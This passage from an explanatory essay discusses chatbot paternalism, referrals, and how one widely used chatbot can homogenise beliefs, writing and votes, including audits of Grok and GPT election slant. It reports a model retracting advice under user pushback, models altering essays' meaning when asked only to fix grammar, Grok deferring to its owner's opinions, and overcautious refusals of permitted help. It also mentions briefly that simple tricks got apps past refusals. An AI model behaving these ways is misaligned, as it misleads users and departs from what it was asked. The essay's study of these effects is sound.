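Forethought's draft similarly tells the model to help even if it disagrees, because "it's their decision, not yours", unless helping would break its rules against causing harm. The chatbot can say once that it disagrees and why, check that he knows which symptoms mean he should stop, and write the plan. Repeating the warning in every reply would pressure him rather than inform him.

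Refusing may not even protect people. Suppose 1,000 such men ask for a plan, and that 2% of those who run with a careful plan collapse, compared with 4% of those who run without one. These numbers are invented. If the chatbot helps them all and they all run, 20 collapse. If it refuses and one man in ten gives up the idea, 900 run and 36 collapse. Refusing would prevent more collapses only if it made more than half of them give up. Plans might also encourage men to run who would otherwise have stayed at home, but 1,800 men would have to run with plans before helping caused as many collapses as refusing.

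This reasoning assumes that the user is competent. It doesn't apply in the same way to a 14-year-old, someone who is drunk, or someone who hasn't slept for three nights and suddenly wants to give away his savings. Sharma and colleagues hold that immediate safety should come before empowerment for a user in an acute crisis. A chatbot can judge competence only from the conversation, so it will sometimes be wrong. When a decision is permanent and can wait, the chatbot can suggest waiting until the next day, which is only a minor delay for a competent user.

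As with unrequested corrections, protecting other people isn't paternalistic. If the man planned to take his ten-year-old son along on the race, the chatbot should object for the boy's sake. If Nadia had decided to keep quiet about months of missed rounds, the chatbot shouldn't help her write a false entry on the sheet, however firmly she had made up her mind.

### When to refer someone to a professional

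A referral helps when the professional can do something the chatbot can't. A cardiologist can test how the runner's heart responds to exercise, and an employment lawyer can read Nadia's contract and represent her if she loses her job for speaking up. A referral that replaces an answer the chatbot could have given avoids the question. It may also do more to end an awkward exchange than to meet a need, as with the model that withdrew its migraine advice when a user challenged it.

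No profession can settle whether Paul's circumstances excuse him. If Nadia asks that and the chatbot tells her to consult a lawyer, it has answered a different question. It could discuss the moral question with her and suggest a lawyer or a union representative for the legal one. It could also suggest what to ask them, such as whether the law protects staff who report a colleague to an outside inspector.

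Referral is harder when someone has already tried the obvious help. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the users who relied heavily on Claude had no working support from other people. Some dismissed the alternatives, and one complaint was that therapy "never fixed it for six years". Advising such a person to see a therapist tells her nothing new. The chatbot might ask what went wrong with the therapy and whether a different kind might suit her, and help her write an email requesting an appointment. If she is in immediate danger, it should immediately tell her how to reach emergency help, even if she has heard that before.

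## One adviser for very many people

A union representative who misunderstands the rules on reporting colleagues will mislead the few dozen people she advises, while other representatives get the rules right. A model that misunderstands those rules may mislead staff in thousands of care homes in the same way. Advice can therefore help each person who takes it and still leave the group worse off, because everyone who follows it makes the same mistakes.

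### When everyone asks the same chatbot

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, such as whether a bypass would shorten the average journey through their town. Each voter is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average about 61 of them vote correctly, and the number rarely falls below 51, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published this kind of argument in 1785.

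Now suppose they all ask a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, and follow it. Each voter is right more often than before. But they all vote the same way, so the majority is right only when the chatbot is, and the risk of a wrong decision rises from about 2% to 20%.

The table shows what happens if only some voters follow the chatbot and the rest decide for themselves.

| Voters who follow the chatbot | Average voter is right | Majority is right when the chatbot is right | Majority is right when the chatbot is wrong | Majority is right overall |
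|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | over 99% | 81% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | over 99% | 34% | 87% |
| 40 | 68% | over 99% | under 1% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A few chatbot followers among 101 voters do little harm, but 40 are enough to lose the whole benefit of independent judgement. When the chatbot is wrong, 51 of the other 61 voters would have to be right for the majority to be right.

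The result depends on voters being right more often than not. If a popular falsehood reduced each voter's accuracy to 45%, the majority would be right only about 16% of the time, and voters would do far better to follow the chatbot. Real voters also share newspapers, friends and prejudices, so their errors aren't fully independent even without a chatbot. The calculation doesn't apply to questions of priorities, such as whether a shorter journey is worth the loss of a wood.

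### What people stop learning

The voters who follow the chatbot still have their own knowledge, even if they don't use it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens if people stop acquiring it. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a programming language works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as why one company's software keeps crashing. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug learns about both. She can fix her own system, and if she explains the bug on a public forum, she also adds a little to general knowledge. If an AI finds the bug for her, she has little reason to investigate, and nobody posts the explanation.

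In their mathematical model, the precision of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + L) + Σ²,

where L is what people's learning adds and Σ² measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. For example, if Σ² is 0.1 and both X and L are 5, the right side is 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so X stays at 5. If AI halves L to 2.5 and L stays there, X falls gradually to about 3.9.

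But the amount people learn, L, may not stay at that level. In the model, knowledge of a particular case is useless without the general knowledge to interpret it, so as general knowledge shrinks, people have less reason to learn anything. When little general knowledge is left, halving it reduces the learning needed to maintain it to about a quarter. If people respond by cutting their learning to less than a quarter, general knowledge eventually disappears, which the paper calls knowledge collapse. If they make a smaller cut, some of it survives.

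Moderately accurate AI advice makes people better off in this model, but very accurate advice can make them worse off in the long run. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, says this implies a temporary moratorium on such AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums, always help in the model.

No one has observed such a collapse. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the result depends on how sharply people cut back their learning when AI improves, which nobody has measured. The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, where questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Programmers may be learning less, or working through the same problems in private chats. They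 may also be spending the time they save on harder problems, which could add to general knowledge.

The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own, although the paper mentions that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. In an extension where AI does add some, general knowledge can still shrink but doesn't disappear. The accuracy cap is therefore hard to defend, since it would give people worse medical or financial advice now to prevent a loss that may never happen.

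### Whether opinions get stuck

Chatbots could also narrow the range of opinions people hold. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and stays that way. They describe a loop in which a model learns opinions from its users and repeats them, and users mistake the repetition for independent support. The model then learns from the users' increased confidence. In their mathematical version, n users settle on a false belief if

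n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is the weight the model gives each user's opinion and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the model's. With 100 users, the condition holds if both weights are above 0.1. This seems to make lock-in certain for a chatbot with a billion users, but Qiu and colleagues note that the weight given to each person tends to fall as a group grows. If the model gave each user a weight of 1/n, the left side would equal λ₂, and users could avoid lock-in by discounting what the model says even slightly.

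Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people repeatedly consulting an authority that could see all their opinions. On each of four topics, the group converged near one end of the range. But a small OpenAI model played all 100 people as well as the authority, so this is weak evidence about how real people would behave.

Their observational evidence comes from about 838,000 real conversations with OpenAI models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, variety turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study. They call this early-stage evidence, since something else may have changed at the same time. What people write to a chatbot may also differ from what they believe.

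A related model, in Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), suggests that the design of the system matters. People in the model form beliefs by averaging the views of those they listen to, while an AI averages everyone's views and feeds the result back. Some ways of weighting people's views reliably bring the group closer to the truth if the AI retrains slowly, but none do if it retrains quickly, because it then learns mostly from beliefs it has already shaped. Several local AIs, each learning from people who know about one topic, help at any speed, and replacing them with a single global one makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. The AI in this model learns only from people's beliefs, whereas a real chatbot can also read a new study, which might correct an error that all its users share.

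### Whether writing becomes more alike

Experiments on writing give more direct evidence, and some show the same pattern as the voting example. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but also more similar to one another. The review also describes a study of 880,000 texts whose style became simpler and more uniform while their core content stayed the same.

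Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that using a model can also change the content of people's writing. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Essays by heavy users were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. But participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

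A second test in the same study avoids that problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise them using an expert's feedback. The students' own revisions had changed their essays in various directions, but the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction regardless of company. The meaning shifted even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, and a model asked to fix the grammar added "until we can implement them efficiently".

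It is harder to tell whether public debate has become more uniform. Researchers often measure this by converting texts into lists of numbers and calculating how similar the lists are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that one common version of this measure mostly tracks the length of the texts. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to either 10 or 150 words, and the longer versions scored as more alike. The gap was eight times the change Liu had reported. After they corrected for length, the difference between conservatives and liberals disappeared. The two camps had become more alike between 2019 and 2022, but this stopped before ChatGPT's release. The problem mainly affects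 studies that follow texts over time or compare texts of different lengths, so it doesn't undermine every experiment on writing.

### When the owner has opinions

The owner of a model used by many people can also influence them all at once. Two episodes in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI).

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of X, Musk's social network, about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that it did so even when their questions had nothing to do with the subject. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could review every change, and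 to stop employees from changing them without a review. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

In July, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison describes testing this in *Grok* (Willison, 2025). He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own past statements and replied "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

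The system prompt that Grok showed Willison contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison guessed that the model had inferred from xAI's ownership that it should. xAI soon gave a similar explanation, saying the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, so it looked for its company's. xAI then added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

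If both explanations are right, a rule against biased instructions would have covered the political message that someone deliberately inserted in May, but not the July case, in which Grok followed Musk without being told to.

Published prompts help only if they are complete. xAI also blamed a system prompt for antisemitic posts that Grok made in July. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that some of the text xAI blamed is missing from its published prompt history. An owner can also influence a model through its training or its choice of search results, neither of which appears in a prompt. These methods may be more effective than slipping arguments into unrelated chats, which barely changed opinions in the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion.

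### Checking a promise of objectivity

In March 2026 OpenAI publicly committed never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also described commitments to optimise replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time in the product that doesn't benefit them.

The promise about system messages would bar OpenAI from ordering something like the South African episode. It doesn't cover slants from training, unintended slants, or products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

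Outsiders could partly check ChatGPT for political slant by putting the same questions to it and to the underlying model, which developers can reach through the API. If ChatGPT favoured one party and the underlying model didn't, something in the product would be responsible, which might be the system message, memory or web search. The comparison couldn't show what anyone intended, and it would miss a slant present in both.

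A better check would let an independent auditor read the system messages. OpenAI could publish a digital fingerprint of each message when it comes into use, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. The auditor could then confirm that she was reading what ChatGPT had received. She would also need internal records or employees' testimony to judge intent.

Before the 2026 midterm elections, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models through the API whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

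OpenAI objected that people who use ChatGPT don't get such answers. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the consumer apps had refused to choose, although Parikh said that simple tricks got them to make similar recommendations. The forced choice also hides how strong each preference is. A model that rated every Democrat 51 out of 100 and every Republican 49 would name the Democrat every time.

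The audit doesn't show that either owner ordered the slant. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it couldn't search the web, so its picks depended heavily on its search results. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39% of its answers. The researchers also detected extra instructions in some Grok requests but couldn't read them, as an auditor with more access could have.

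### The case for a common source

Many people already get their facts from sources that are less accurate than a good chatbot. If a partisan channel repeats a falsehood every night, its viewers all make the same mistake, like the voters who were right only 45% of the time. A chatbot that corrects the falsehood makes each viewer better informed and the majority more likely to be right. It can also spend more time with each viewer than any fact-checker can. Kotran, who usually leans towards pessimism, takes this possibility seriously in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (2026), and answers his own question "Definitely maybe". He first became interested in the idea through a simulation by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, so part of the case for optimism also rests on simulation.

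The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said in October 2026 that chatbots could become a default source of facts within a decade, though he considers this neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’*). He expects them to make fewer errors as companies connect them to search and other tools. He compared the change to that of Wikipedia, which people once distrusted and many now treat as authoritative. He expects "virtually all" simple factual questions, such as who is running for office, to go to chatbots, while journalists concentrate more on contested ones.

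That division seems sensible, since one accurate source for candidates' names does little harm. But even on simple facts, chatbots can give everyone the same wrong answer. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation which found that a website run by one man had become a key source for chatbots' answers about the midterms. He meant no harm, but the chatbots repeated his errors. After the Post raised the problem, ChatGPT cited the site far less often, while Anthropic's citations of it increased.

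### What might keep judgements independent

Having several providers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose the 101 voters split about evenly among three chatbots, each right 80% of the time, and follow their advice. If the chatbots' errors are independent, the majority of voters is right whenever at least two chatbots are, which is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. With five chatbots, it is right about 94% of the time. But if the three chatbots, each still right 80% of the time overall, all fail together on 10% of questions, perhaps because they rely on the same website, the majority is right only about 87% of the time. Abdulhai and colleagues found that different companies' models make similar edits, which suggests that the models share some tendencies.

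Models can also differ too much. In Convovo's audit, Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than one race in ten. If Republicans chose one and Democrats the other, the country would have two advisers, but voters on each side would mostly hear what they already believed.

Outside audits can find shared errors and opposite slants, especially if researchers test the consumer apps as well as the API and repeat the tests after each update. Somebody then has to act on the results. Narayanan wants journalists to have a say in how AI companies shape their algorithms, and compares this to Meta's Oversight Board. Such a board might have objected to the one-man website before the election, but it would need access to the companies' systems and financial independence from them.

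A chatbot can also preserve independent judgement by showing people where informed sources disagree and why. Suppose it explained the evidence on the bypass to the 101 voters instead of giving them a verdict, and this raised each voter's accuracy from 60% to 65%. If their errors stayed independent, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time, even though each voter would be right less often than if they copied a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. In practice, everyone would read much the same explanation, so a mistake in it could mislead them together. Someone who has to decide alone, such as a driver choosing a route, would do better with the verdict.
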